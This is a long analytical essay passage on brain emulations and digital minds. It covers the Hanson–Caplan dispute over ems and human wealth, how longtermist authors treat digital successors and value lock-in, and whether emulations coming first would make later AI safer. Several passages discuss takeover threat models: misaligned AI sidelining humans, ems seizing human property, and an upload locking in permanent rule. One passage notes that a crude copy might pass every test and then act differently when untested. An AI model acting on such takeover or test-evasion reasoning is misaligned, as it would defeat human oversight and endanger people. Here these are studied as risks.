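Caplan considers monthly doubling absurd. Hanson bases it partly on how quickly factories could copy themselves, and partly on the jumps in growth that followed the start of farming and of industry. Caplan replies that an economy growing that fast would run into one bottleneck after another, including planning laws and scarce resources. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. If they raised it from 3% to 6% a year, the $10,000 would become $10,600 after a year, and a $600 gain is far too little to replace a salary. Wages could collapse even in a slower economy, so if Hanson's growth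 estimate is too high, humans with modest savings might lose their wages without becoming rich.

Caplan thinks Hanson's scenario would be very good for humans who do have capital. He objects to calling them "marginalized", since they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. He compares them to General Motors' shareholders, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars. Hanson said he used such words because people at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of events, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while.

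### Could humans keep their wealth?

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave human property alone. Ems would want to protect their own property, and they might also have human friends, much as we know and like some retirees today.

Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a human year is about 40%. His figure requires about 100 generations in that year. The typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so each generation would last ten subjective years. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 in a human year, and the chance would be about 18%. Hanson expects em careers to last about a century. If generations lasted that long, there would be ten in a human year, and the chance would be about 5%.

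These figures depend on the invented 0.5% and on the risk staying the same across generations. The risk might fall if ems got used to respecting human property. Caplan expects it to rise, because ems would soon have a separate identity and few human friends. But with 40 generations a year, keeping the annual risk below 1% would still require a risk below about one in 4,000 per generation.

Hanson said Caplan had mistaken a reasonable hope for a guarantee. He said the em era might last only a year or two by human clocks, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after that. Caplan answered that his own argument made it likely that humans would be wiped out within a year, and asked what was wrong with it.

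Hanson's own 1994 essay adds to the worry. He pointed out that short people don't kill all the tall people, because the two groups are thoroughly mixed and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart and have different cultures, so he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people. But in the world he later described, humans live far from the em cities and think a thousand times more slowly than most of the inhabitants. To a typical em there, a human friend's one-minute story would seem to last almost seventeen hours. Few such friendships seem likely to last, although slow, retired ems would have more in common with humans.

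Caplan isn't worried, because he expects employers to copy docile people. In another post on Econlib, he says that biological humans will stay in charge if their machines are psychologically robot-like, but that ems who resemble humans will probably do terrible things to biological humans. Ems who are more fully human would have lives that add more to the world, but they may also be more dangerous to biological humans, which is a problem for anyone who wants an em world to be good for both groups. Caplan thinks the em era is astronomically unlikely but hopes it comes because humans would be rich, whereas Hanson approves of it largely because of the ems.

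### From 5.0 to 4.9

On 13 June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. They were the Earth as it is, the em era as Hanson describes it, and an em era that ends in human extinction within one year. Hanson took these as questions about the value of the whole future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best. He gave the following ratings:

- Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally: 2.
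- Humanity reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of going further: 5.
- Humanity reaches the em stage, but biological humans go extinct a year later: 4.9.

Caplan, appalled, wrote on Econlib that the extinction of mankind would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied the next day that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 in the total value of the future universe was "a HUGE harm", because that total is huge.

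Hanson therefore counts the death of every biological human, while ems carry on, as a fall of 0.1, which is 1% of the distance between the worst future and the best. If that distance were worth a quadrillion good lives, 1% of it would be ten trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Hanson can therefore consistently call the loss huge and still give it very little weight compared with the rest of the future.

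In Hanson's ratings, never developing AI lowers a future's score by three points, thirty times as much as losing all biological humans. He rates an em world in which biological humans die within a year far above a world without AI in which they live out their natural lives. Suppose a precaution would certainly save them but might stop humanity from ever reaching the em stage. Someone maximising expected value with these ratings would reject the precaution if that risk was above one in thirty.

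Hanson gives a 5 because reaching the em stage offers a decent chance of continuing further, so the number doesn't measure how good he thinks an em's life is. Someone who expected something wonderful to come afterwards might also choose 5 even if they thought ems led dreary lives, and might choose a lower number if they thought ems would be happy but would soon destroy themselves.

Much of the disagreement is about consciousness. Caplan asks why "mere simulations" would be conscious. If they aren't, then losing biological humans means losing everyone, and the figure of 4.9 is absurdly high. Hanson mocked this as a numerological theory that only creatures built from the right kind of atom have moral value, but his reply doesn't explain why ems would be conscious.

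Even someone who is sure that ems are conscious could rate the extinction far below 4.9, because they think killing eight billion people is terrible whatever happens next. The rating may also depend on how humans go extinct. A commenter on Caplan's post asked how bad it would be if everybody woke up tomorrow inside a computer, with the same mind and a cheap robot body. Biological humans would be gone, but perhaps nobody would have died. Caplan was thinking of robots wiping people out, and Hanson's 4.9 doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

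### Is a life worth living enough?

Seth Baum (2017), reviewing *The Age of Em* for the journal *Futures*, welcomed its use of social science and called it by far the most detailed description of an em world, though he thought it sometimes went into too much detail. He was not persuaded by Hanson's claim that an em takeover would be good for the world and that people should therefore pursue it.

The claim has two parts, and one can accept the first without the second. A life is worth living if it is even slightly better than nothing, which is a low bar when people might have had much better lives. Suppose the same computers could run either a trillion ems whose lives are worth one unit each, or a hundred billion ems with more leisure and security whose lives are worth twenty. The smaller population has twice the total value, so someone who adds up value as Hanson's argument requires should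 prefer it and want limits on copying. Hanson's own rating of 5 also leaves room for better futures, since half the scale is above it.

Hanson replies that we don't get to choose between such different futures. He thinks people overestimate their influence over distant events, and that at most we could make an upload world arrive a little sooner or more smoothly. Global limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. He calls our rich age a "dreamtime", a brief exception to the rule that creatures live near subsistence. He expects living standards to fall back to that level eventually, with or without ems, unless a government that spans the universe imposes strong regulation.

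If Hanson is right, it's unfair to compare the em world with a paradise that nobody can build. But this is mainly a reason to make the best of an em world if one is coming, and a much weaker reason to hasten it. It also doesn't rule out modest improvements. Hanson suggested taxing uploads if voters demanded action, and a government that can collect such a tax could spend part of it to give poor ems an occasional day off.

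Hanson accepts that some readers will still find the em world repellent. He says parents may disown children who oppose their values strongly enough, but should first try hard to see things from the children's point of view. He asks his readers to do the same for ems.

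## How did longtermist authors of 2020 to 2022 treat digital descendants?

Toby Ord, Holden Karnofsky, William MacAskill, and Carl Shulman writing with Nick Bostrom all allowed that digital minds could carry on humanity's future, and none of them required a successful future to be biological. They worried more that someone would permanently fix the rules of a digital world before anyone knew which rules were good, or that humans and digital minds would fail to share that world.

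These authors are all associated with longtermism. The philosopher MacAskill defined it for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, as the belief that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time".

### Who counts as a successor?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation of the word "humanity". Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and arguments. If we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word to include them.

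An upload of an ordinary person easily passes Ord's test because, unlike a rented arithmetic module, she can feel ashamed of what she did yesterday and behave better tomorrow. If such modules replaced every whole mind, Bostrom would say that intelligent life had survived in a worthless form, but humanity in Ord's sense would have ended, because nobody would be left who could respond to moral arguments.

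Ord's test doesn't mention consciousness. Someone who thinks uploads feel nothing could still accept that uploads weigh moral reasons, since they would make the same arguments as the people they were copied from. She would then have to say that humanity had survived, even though animals would be the only beings left who could benefit from what the uploads did.

The new agents also have to come from us. Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants" because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth if we die out. Uploads qualify whether they count as humans or as descendants. Convergence Analysis accepts the odd consequence that the destruction of humanity's potential might not be bad at all if unrelated beings would make good use of our part of the universe.

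### When is potential lost?

A takeover by a single upload destroys humanity's potential if nobody can ever reverse it. An encyclopedia entry on *The Precipice* gives a permanent totalitarian dystopia as an example of an existential catastrophe without extinction. But suppose that after a century, a visitor persuades the upload in charge to let others settle new planets. Humanity has wasted a century but kept its potential. If she had edited herself so that no argument could move her, humanity would have lost its potential on the day of the edit, even if nobody on Earth noticed.

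Ord says that humanity's potential is what we can achieve through the combined actions of every human. Whether people in a subsistence emulation economy have lost that potential depends on what "can" means. If it includes anything they could do by acting together, a trillion uploads could stop making copies and work less, so they keep their potential for as long as they would still choose something better. But if "can" covers only what people could realistically bring about, competitors who don't trust each other may have lost their potential long before competition changes what they would choose.

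The shared emulation society keeps its potential as long as both groups can still persuade each other and change the law.

Ord's definition works somewhat better than Bostrom's 2002 definition for Torres's happy religious zealots, who exterminate humanity and colonise the cosmos. If no argument could ever change their minds, Ord can say that the capacity to push towards what is right has vanished, however much they enjoy themselves. But if they are only stubborn and might repent in a thousand years, he would have to call the massacre an atrocity that left humanity's potential intact. The encyclopedia entry makes the same distinction for other disasters, so even one that killed most people would not be existential if the survivors recovered and resumed their progress.

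### What digital people could do

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, from Karnofsky's 2021 series "The Most Important Century", describes digital life more fully than any other of these works. He mostly assumes that digital people are just like us, conscious and able to do most jobs, except that they can copy themselves, run at different speeds and live in virtual environments. He also assumes that they have human rights, so his central case excludes many of the worst possibilities.

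Uploads are Karnofsky's main example of digital people, but *Digital People FAQ*, a companion piece, extends the term to minds not copied from a brain if they have moral value and are at least as capable as humans. He thinks neuroscience is nowhere near making uploads possible. He expects them within decades only if advanced AI speeds up research, whereas in Hanson's 1994 scenario uploads arrive before advanced AI.

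Much of the essay builds on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which Karnofsky admires but finds too specific to be a likely forecast. Like Hanson, he expects explosive growth, and he adds that digital people could learn far more about themselves than we can. Today, a trial of meditation needs many volunteers and usually gives an ambiguous answer. A digital person could make a copy, have it meditate for several years at high speed, and see what happened. Copies could also hear the same argument from speakers of different races or sexes to find out whether prejudice affected their judgement.

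Such experiments would use people, though. Suppose a woman makes two copies of herself, one to leave her job and one to stay. If the copies run at a thousand times human speed, she could learn how their year went in about nine hours. But if one copy had a miserable year, a person would have lived through it. Karnofsky says that without well-protected informed consent, such research could involve an enormous amount of abuse.

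Control over virtual environments could do as much harm as good. A digital person who controls her own surroundings need never be hungry or ill, and the software could make it impossible for anyone to hit her. If someone else controls her surroundings, that person has almost unlimited power over her.

Karnofsky defends his assumption that digital people would be conscious partly with an argument about gradually replacing neurons, as Chalmers does. He also imagines arguing with a digital copy of himself that insists it is conscious and cannot be persuaded otherwise. Since the copy reasons exactly as he does from the same facts, he asks what rational basis he could have for thinking it wrong. Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness can answer that an unconscious copy would insist just as firmly, so its insistence is not evidence that it is conscious. Karnofsky accepts that the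 stakes would be lower if digital people felt nothing, but thinks digital people would still determine what happened to the galaxy and everyone in it.

### Why a digital regime could last

Karnofsky thinks digital societies could be much more stable than any so far, because their members need not age and their surroundings need not wear out. Whoever controls the software could also program it to refuse certain changes, or to return the whole community, including the people in it, to an earlier state. For example, if the citizens voted out their president, the software could restore everyone to the morning before the election, with no memory of voting, and could do so every time they voted that way. Outsiders could free them by attacking the server, but it might be light years away.

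He finds this disturbing, though he notes that people could use the same technique to keep dictators out or protect human rights forever. Citizens remain free to change their minds about everything else under a rule that blocks only violence, but not if they are reset after every change of religion.

MacAskill treats uploading as one of several ways to make values last. Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes him as saying that people who want their values to outlive them could create AI agents with similar goals, program an AI with a description of the future they want, or upload themselves. If one group won, its ideology "could in principle persist as long as civilization does". Civilisation would therefore survive an emulation takeover of this kind, under the winning group's values. Hanson lists extinction, collapse and stagnation as separate concerns in MacAskill's book.

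MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also mentions two ways the future could be terrible. Authoritarians might use AI to lock in their ideology forever, or AI systems might seek power for themselves. An upload who took over the world would be both an authoritarian and a computer program. She seems to belong with the authoritarians, since her values would be those of a particular human.

MacAskill writes, "The key issue is which values will guide the future" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*). By this standard, a varied and open-minded society of uploads could be a success even with no biological humans left, while a purely biological world under a permanent, narrow-minded ideology would be a failure.

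MacAskill weighs long-lasting changes by their significance (how much better or worse they make the world at any one time), their persistence (how long they last) and their contingency (how far they depend on particular actions). Suppose an upload's rule makes each year six units worse and lasts a million years, so the total loss is six million units. If somebody just as bad would have taken over a thousand years later anyway, stopping her prevents a loss of only six thousand units. Removing the possibility of lock-in would prevent far more harm than defeating one tyrant, and MacAskill prefers removing that risk to ensuring that better values win.

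Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. Cities and firms can last for centuries while their values change, people change during their lives, and old software rots. He also points out that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, so living forever doesn't help anyone take over. MacAskill's argument depends on a ruler who keeps her values and defeats everyone else. Hanson thinks only a very sudden jump in one AI's abilities would produce such a ruler, and he is sceptical of such jumps.

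These are good objections to the idea that an upload left running would keep the same values, but an upload, unlike a city's founders, could be restored from a backup. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that emulation could preserve entire human minds, so that people could later ask them about new choices. For example, a founder might save her mind at forty, and each century officials could start a fresh copy, describe a proposed law and ask whether she approved. Her values would not drift between consultations because each copy would start from the same saved mind. A slanted briefing could still mislead her, and her answer would have no effect unless someone obeyed it.

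### Ways of getting there

Karnofsky judges the route to a digital world as well as the world itself. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, another essay in his series, he ranks four kinds of transition from worst to best:

- Misaligned AI: AI systems with objectives of their own spread through space, and sideline or kill humans.
- Adversarial technological maturity: groups that can copy digital people or AIs without limit race to multiply and expand, and may go to war.
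- Negotiation and governance: countries agree on limits, for example on how many digital people each may create and where they may live.
- Reflection: everybody delays irreversible steps until people have had a long time to decide together what they want.

Digital people could be the main inhabitants after any of the last three scenarios. The second could lead to a takeover by a single upload, and Karnofsky names permanent control by one digital person and her copies as one of its bad results. It could also lead to a subsistence emulation economy, since less careful groups might soon outnumber the rest. Karnofsky adds that the second scenario could be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

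Fear of lock-in could cause a war even if nobody had planned a takeover. A country that expected its rival to establish a permanent regime would have a reason to attack first, and the rival would know this. MacAskill makes a similar argument for ruling out lock-in. If everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values, there would be less pressure to neglect safety or use military force to lock in one's own first. That assurance would be hard to believe if a rival could hide a million digital soldiers in a data centre.

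Karnofsky and MacAskill both like the idea of a long reflection, a phrase Karnofsky credits to Ord. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries working out what a flourishing society is before settling other stars. Uploads could fit a thousand years of debate into one calendar year, but biological humans would hardly have time to join in. A fair reflection might have to run at human speed for at least some of its decisions.

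Somebody would also have to stop impatient groups from leaving early. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests international norms or laws against any country becoming too populous. Enforcing these for uploads would mean counting copies, so inspectors would need access to every large data centre. Hanson thinks MacAskill greatly underestimates the danger of such powerful institutions, and expects values to converge faster under a central authority than under competition. MacAskill might reply that competition could eliminate good values too, but he would still need a way to keep the regulators from becoming permanent rulers.

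Schliesser objects to the "we" in MacAskill's recommendations. He thinks longtermists presume to legislate for humanity without consent from the living, let alone from future people. MacAskill wants to preserve many values and hopes open-minded, morally exploratory ones will guide the future. But Schliesser says accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded people too. A religious community might hold that copying a mind is a sin and refuse to discuss it. If longtermists treat that community as an obstacle to moral progress, Schliesser would expect indignation and political resistance.

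### Sharing the world

The FAQ describes one way humans and digital people could live together, a scenario Karnofsky admits is skewed towards optimism. Uploading is cheap from the start, tens of thousands of people do it, and farsighted regulators give their uploads full legal rights. Each upload begins with a prepaid contract that lets her exist until at least 100 years after the birth of the person she was copied from. The server's owner can't significantly change her surroundings without her consent, and must stop running her if she asks. She can copy herself only if the copy gets similar guarantees.

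These rules would make disposable workers expensive. If an upload costs $100 a year to run, a hospital that wanted a copy of a forty-year-old surgeon for one afternoon would have to pay for sixty years of hardware, or $6,000 before interest. However, Karnofsky doesn't specify how fast she must run. The hospital could slow her to a thousandth of normal speed afterward, which would cut the bill to $6 and make the sixty years feel like about 22 days. To protect her, regulators would have to guarantee her subjective time, not just calendar time.

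Karnofsky expects digital people to become the dominant political and military power, and probably to decide what biological humans' lives are like, even if the two groups stay on good terms. In that case, he thinks humans would have almost unlimited medical technology. He doesn't treat humans' loss of control as a failure in itself.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, published as a book chapter in 2021, explain why humans and digital minds may find it hard to stay on good terms. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. In their hypothetical example, the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 times as much life. Under many theories that value new happy lives, failing to create such minds would be a terrible waste. But once they exist,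 a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful.

Treating uploads and humans equally could harm humans even if we reject utilitarianism. Suppose a government divides $80 trillion a year equally among 8 billion people, so that each gets $10,000. If 800 billion uploads join the scheme, everyone gets about $99 a year. That almost covers an upload's running costs, but a human would soon starve. Humans would also have only 1% of the votes, so they couldn't protect their income or property through elections.

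*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post, argues that the paper confuses a mind that is better at using resources with a larger group of minds, each of which may have quite ordinary claims. Copying produces only the larger group. This matters for emulations because many of them might enjoy life no more than we do, so someone who refuses to add up small claims could resist the group's demands. But emulations are also cheap and fast, which gives each one more life for the same money, so the objection removes only part of the problem.

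Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would get almost everything she wanted. Humans might also be at least 90% as satisfied as if they had kept everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the economy had grown a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's entire output. This is persuasive for people who want comfort and security, but it would not satisfy someone who mainly wants humans to stay in charge.

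The authors say the harder task is stopping either side from breaking the agreement later. They accept that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A government therefore couldn't justify limiting uploads' reproduction just because they are made of silicon. But if humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably restrict that too. Governments could require a bond to support each copy, issue permits, or make copies share one vote. These rules would be fair to uploads if humans would accept them for themselves in the same position.

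A more troubling suggestion is to design most digital minds to support human rights and privileges. Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why this might be less objectionable than engineering a child's loyalties. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and they might avoid creating suppressed desires that conflict with the ones they chose. Neither reason works well for an upload, who already has the preferences of the person she came from. Adding loyalty might well create that kind of conflict in her. It would be better to ask for volunteers who already care about biological humans, although their copies could still change their minds.

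| Work | Do digital minds count? | What would be a failure? | What remains open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Yes, if they are moral agents who come from us | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Whether potential includes what people could do only by all cooperating |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Yes, whether or not they are copies of a human brain | Abuse, or a hasty lock-in of a bad or mediocre society | Who writes the first rules |
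| MacAskill, 2022 | They can carry human values forward; he judges the future by those values | Permanent rule by flawed values | How to restrain the institutions that prevent lock-in |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2021 | Yes, equally if their functions and experiences match ours | Either group tramples the other, or digital minds suffer on a huge scale | How to keep the bargain stable |

### What changed by 2025

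MacAskill has since put more weight on how good the future is if we survive. In the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, he discusses a series of essays arguing that improving surviving futures deserves equal priority with preventing catastrophe. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 20% of its potential, the expected value is 18% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 20%, while improving surviving futures from 20% to 25% of their potential would raise it to 22.5%. On numbers like these, how much better an emulation world could be matters more than whether it counts as a catastrophe.

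Forethought's series *Better Futures* (2025) considers whether people would aim at the good after AI reached human level, and whether groups with different values could reach good outcomes through trade. For example, biological humans might give up distant galaxies in return for secure possession of Earth. It also considers threats. An owner of uploads who demanded payment for not torturing them could leave everyone worse off than if no one had bargained.

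In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the vision of an ethical coexistence between humans and digital minds was "just a void", and that even as a moral philosopher he had no clue what a good society of this kind looked like. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) had already "very tentatively" made some proposals for how the two could live together.

People still disagree about what counts as extinction. In the *Discussion Thread* for a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained about a footnote to the motion. Under the footnote's definition, humanity would not be extinct if AI killed every biological human and the AI continued to exist. The commenter thought this completely changed the motion's meaning, and most people who voted without reading the footnote would probably agree.

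## If emulations came before other advanced AI, would humanity have won?

Humanity would probably not have won yet. Most writers who have examined this order of events expect emulations to go on to build more advanced AI, so humanity would still face the danger from that AI. The AI safety researcher Anna Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Writers mainly disagree about whether having emulations first would leave humanity better prepared for more advanced AI.

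Suppose the first emulations are faithful copies of ordinary people, and nobody has yet built human-level AI by another route. This assumption is generous, because Karnofsky expects emulations only after advanced AI has sped up neuroscience, and Saad (2025) describes progress on detailed emulations as modest compared with progress in AI and says such emulations may not be feasible for decades.

### Changing the order of inventions

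In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence which technologies came first.

For example, scientists might one day be able to make a deadly new virus, and also to produce a vaccine against any virus within a week. The world ends up with both technologies whichever comes first, but if the virus does, millions of people may die before a vaccine exists. The virus may do little harm if scientists can already make vaccines that quickly.

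Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) apply similar reasoning to the intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI quickly leads to systems far more capable than all of humanity. They recommend ways to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. On this view, research that makes AI safe should advance faster than research that only makes it powerful.

Emulation is harder to classify than a vaccine, which does little except protect people. An upload could design safety measures, but it could also design a dangerous AI. Emulation is protective only if it helps the world handle later AI by enough to outweigh any harm that emulations do first.

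### Why emulations might be safer than other AI

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons to think emulations would be safer than AI built from scratch, and doubts all of them. *Superintelligence 27*, another post from the online reading group, summarises the chapter.

One reason to answer yes is that emulations would inherit human motives. An upload of a kind nurse would already care about her patients, so nobody would have to work out how to program kindness. Designers of AI built from scratch have to give it motives, and they may choose badly or fail to produce the ones they chose.

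But an upload may be able to do profitable work before it is accurate enough to keep the nurse's kindness. A firm that only wanted its accounts done would have little reason to wait for a better copy. A cruder one might sound just like the nurse in every test and then act quite differently in an untested situation.

Bostrom also doubts that human nature is a good template, since people are often not very nice. One commenter in the reading group suggested learning from elephants, which don't hunt or make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

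It would probably be easier to choose the right humans. In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests using existing psychological knowledge to select candidates for emulation, and designing institutions that reward uploads for behaving well. Such selection would screen out some obviously dangerous people. But nobody has ever been able to make a million copies of herself, so no candidate would have a record of how she behaves with that ability.

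Modification also weakens the second reason, that people understand emulations' behaviour better. We know roughly how people react to boredom, flattery and fear, but Bostrom replies that we know much less about how modified emulations would behave, and that people could design an AI to be easy to understand. Emulations are therefore most predictable at first, before editing causes their values to drift.

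The third reason is that emulations might produce a slower transition. If uploads are only faster and more numerous than humans, not much smarter, governments may have longer to react. Bostrom isn't sure the transition would be slower. He also sees a disadvantage in a slow transition, which would give rivals time to catch up and so make a multipolar outcome more likely.

According to the reading-group post, emulation technology might also arrive abruptly. A model of nine tenths of a brain may be unable to do a job, so employers might notice nothing unusual until the last part worked. They could then fill thousands of vacancies at once with copies of the first successful upload.

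### What uploads could do about later AI

Uploads might also make the world safer by supervising stronger AI when it arrives. If an AI makes a thousand decisions a minute, a human supervisor has 0.06 seconds to check each one. An upload who runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as a full minute, and could ask a few copies of herself for a second opinion.

The gap in power between the AI and everyone else would be smaller too. An AI that can copy itself and think quickly has an enormous advantage over biological humans, but less of one over uploads, who can do the same. The AI might still be smarter or better suited to its work.

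Uploads would probably also want the right to inspect large data centres for stolen copies of themselves, and the same inspections could reveal an illegal AI project. Shulman thought that groups of loyal copies could help solve global coordination problems, and agreeing not to build dangerous AI is one such problem.

It's harder to say whether emulations would reduce the incentive to build other AI. A firm that can copy its best engineer has less reason to pay for other AI to do the same work. But emulations would also make the economy grow faster. If the share of output spent on AI research fell by half while total output grew tenfold, AI research would get five times as much money.

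### Why the uploads might build it anyway

In her talk, Salamon lists four states in which she thinks the world could stay permanently: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, and human extinction. Neither the present nor a world of emulations is stable. If human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so emulation leads either to general AI or to a lasting halt in research.

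Uploads might not choose the halt, even though a better AI could take both their jobs and their hardware. Biological humans are in a similar position today and build AI anyway. In a competitive emulation economy, an AI that did a lawyer's work on a tenth of the hardware would make its owner rich, even if every emulated lawyer wished that nobody had invented it. Such an AI may well be possible. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a tangled program that is hard to improve, and there is no reason to expect that evolution found the most efficient design for a computer.

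A lasting halt might not be a win either. If the uploads banned only AI smarter than themselves and continued the rest of science, they might still reach technological maturity and have an excellent future. If they could enforce the ban only by stopping all research in computing and neuroscience, they could stagnate permanently, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. The enforcers could also become the totalitarian government that Salamon lists among the stable states.

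Bostrom calls the later arrival of AI a second transition. He gives several reasons why it might be less dangerous than a direct transition from biological humans to AI:

- It should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI.
- Controlling an AI is probably easier when the difference in ability between the AI and its controllers is smaller.
- If the emulations were smarter than present-day humans, they might be better at working out how to make AI safe.
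- The group that led in emulation could extend its lead, and might then develop AI with little interference from competitors.

The last reason is the most double-edged, because a group that nobody can interfere with is free to be careful but can also take over the world. Whether its lead helps therefore depends on who the group is.

Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk in the first transition, but he finds its effect on the combined risk of both transitions unclear. He thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and who worry less about the second transition and multipolar outcomes.

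### Four years or four thousand?

Salamon thinks emulation probably improves our chances, partly because it could give careful people more time. She points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a race towards AI had the same lead, reached emulation first and ran uploaded researchers a thousand times faster than biological brains, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up.

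This calculation depends on very fast hardware. If the first uploads ran only five times faster than humans, they would get 20 years of thinking time in the four years. The calculation also depends on the leader's rivals having no uploads for all four years. If a rival began running uploads after one year, the leader would have had a thousand years of thinking time alone. After that, both sides would think equally fast, and the speedup would no longer give the leader an advantage.

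Commenters in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, debated this question. One estimated that humanity has at most 150 years to make AI safe without emulation, and more likely 50 to 80, whereas people who dominated emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem. But unless safety researchers obtained most of the emulations, careless developers would gain extra years too, and the odds of winning the race would stay about the same.

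Another commenter replied that whoever dominated emulation could take time to think, with no strong reason to rush into building AI, since it would give them little they didn't already have. The first commenter answered that people might rush anyway through "natural stupidity", so somebody should develop enough theory beforehand to make delay respectable. This seems to me only partly right, because theory would do little to restrain a competitor who expects to lose.

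 A leader who is merely impatient might listen, but one who fears that a rival is about to catch up probably won't.

More time to think may also be less useful than it sounds. If training an AI system takes three months on the best computers available, researchers who run a thousand times faster must wait what feels like 250 years for the result. They could do a great deal of mathematics in the meantime, but very few experiments. The extra years would help a lot if making AI safe is mostly a matter of finding the right theory, but much less if people learn mainly by building systems and seeing what goes wrong.

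Salamon thinks uploads would find AI easier to keep track of because computers would seem slow to them. She quotes a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Better computers make dangerous projects easier, but uploads would speed up along with the computers, so an AI program running on the same hardware as its supervisors would not seem to them to get faster each year.

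Employers could also vet uploaded safety researchers by testing them repeatedly from a saved state, as Shulman describes for choosing loyal officials. Salamon compares such arrangements to Foucault's Panopticon, a prison built for constant surveillance, and says moral objections might prevent them.

### How much safer must the second transition be?

Developing emulations first adds a transition with its own risk, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the later AI transition safer by enough to offset that risk. Some invented numbers illustrate how much safer it must be.

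Suppose that going directly to advanced AI carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, so humanity has a 70% chance of coming through. If emulations come first, the emulation transition carries a 10% risk, and the AI transition that follows carries a risk of *q*. Humanity must survive both, and the chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − *q*). The detour pays if

0.9 × (1 − *q*) > 0.7

Dividing both sides by 0.9 gives 1 − *q* > 0.778, so *q* must be below about 22%. If the later AI transition carries a 25% risk, the total risk is 32.5%, so emulation has left humanity worse off even though it made AI safer. If the later transition carries a 15% risk, the total is 23.5%, and developing emulations first was a good idea.

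In general, if *d* is the risk of going directly to AI and *e* is the risk of the emulation transition, *q* must be less than (*d* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). The table gives this limit for other values.

| Risk of the emulation transition | Direct AI risk of 10% | Direct AI risk of 30% | Direct AI risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 26.3% | 47.4% |
| 10% | Cannot pay | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| 20% | Cannot pay | 12.5% | 37.5% |

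Developing emulations first is easiest to justify for people who are pessimistic about AI. If emulations carry a 10% existential risk, developing them first must raise the chance of surviving the AI transition by a ninth to offset that risk, for example from 50% to 55.6%, or from 90% to 100%. This fits Bostrom's remark that emulation looks better to those who doubt that humans can control AI.

The formula assumes that the second transition definitely happens. If there were a one in four chance that uploads would stop AI research permanently and harmlessly, the limit in the original example would rise from 22% to almost 30%, and later AI would hardly need to be safer. The formula also treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good. If competition among uploads made those futures 10% less valuable on average, the limit would fall to about 14%.

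### What the 2011 workshop concluded

Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer start to general AI. A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, reached a more cautious conclusion. The LessWrong discussion quotes the workshop report, which Salamon wrote with Luke Muehlhauser.

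The report put humanity's chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. Because that chance is so low, a small improvement in the later odds would justify developing emulations first. If anything short of a win counts as failure and the emulation transition carries a 10% risk, the chance of winning the later AI transition would have to rise to only about 15.6%. Even if the emulation transition carried a 50% risk, 28% would be enough.

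Yet the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The participants treated timing as the most important tiebreaker. They thought work on emulation would, if anything, make machine superintelligence arrive sooner, and that earlier arrival reduced the chance of a win. According to the report, the workshop's method of gathering estimates had many shortcomings.

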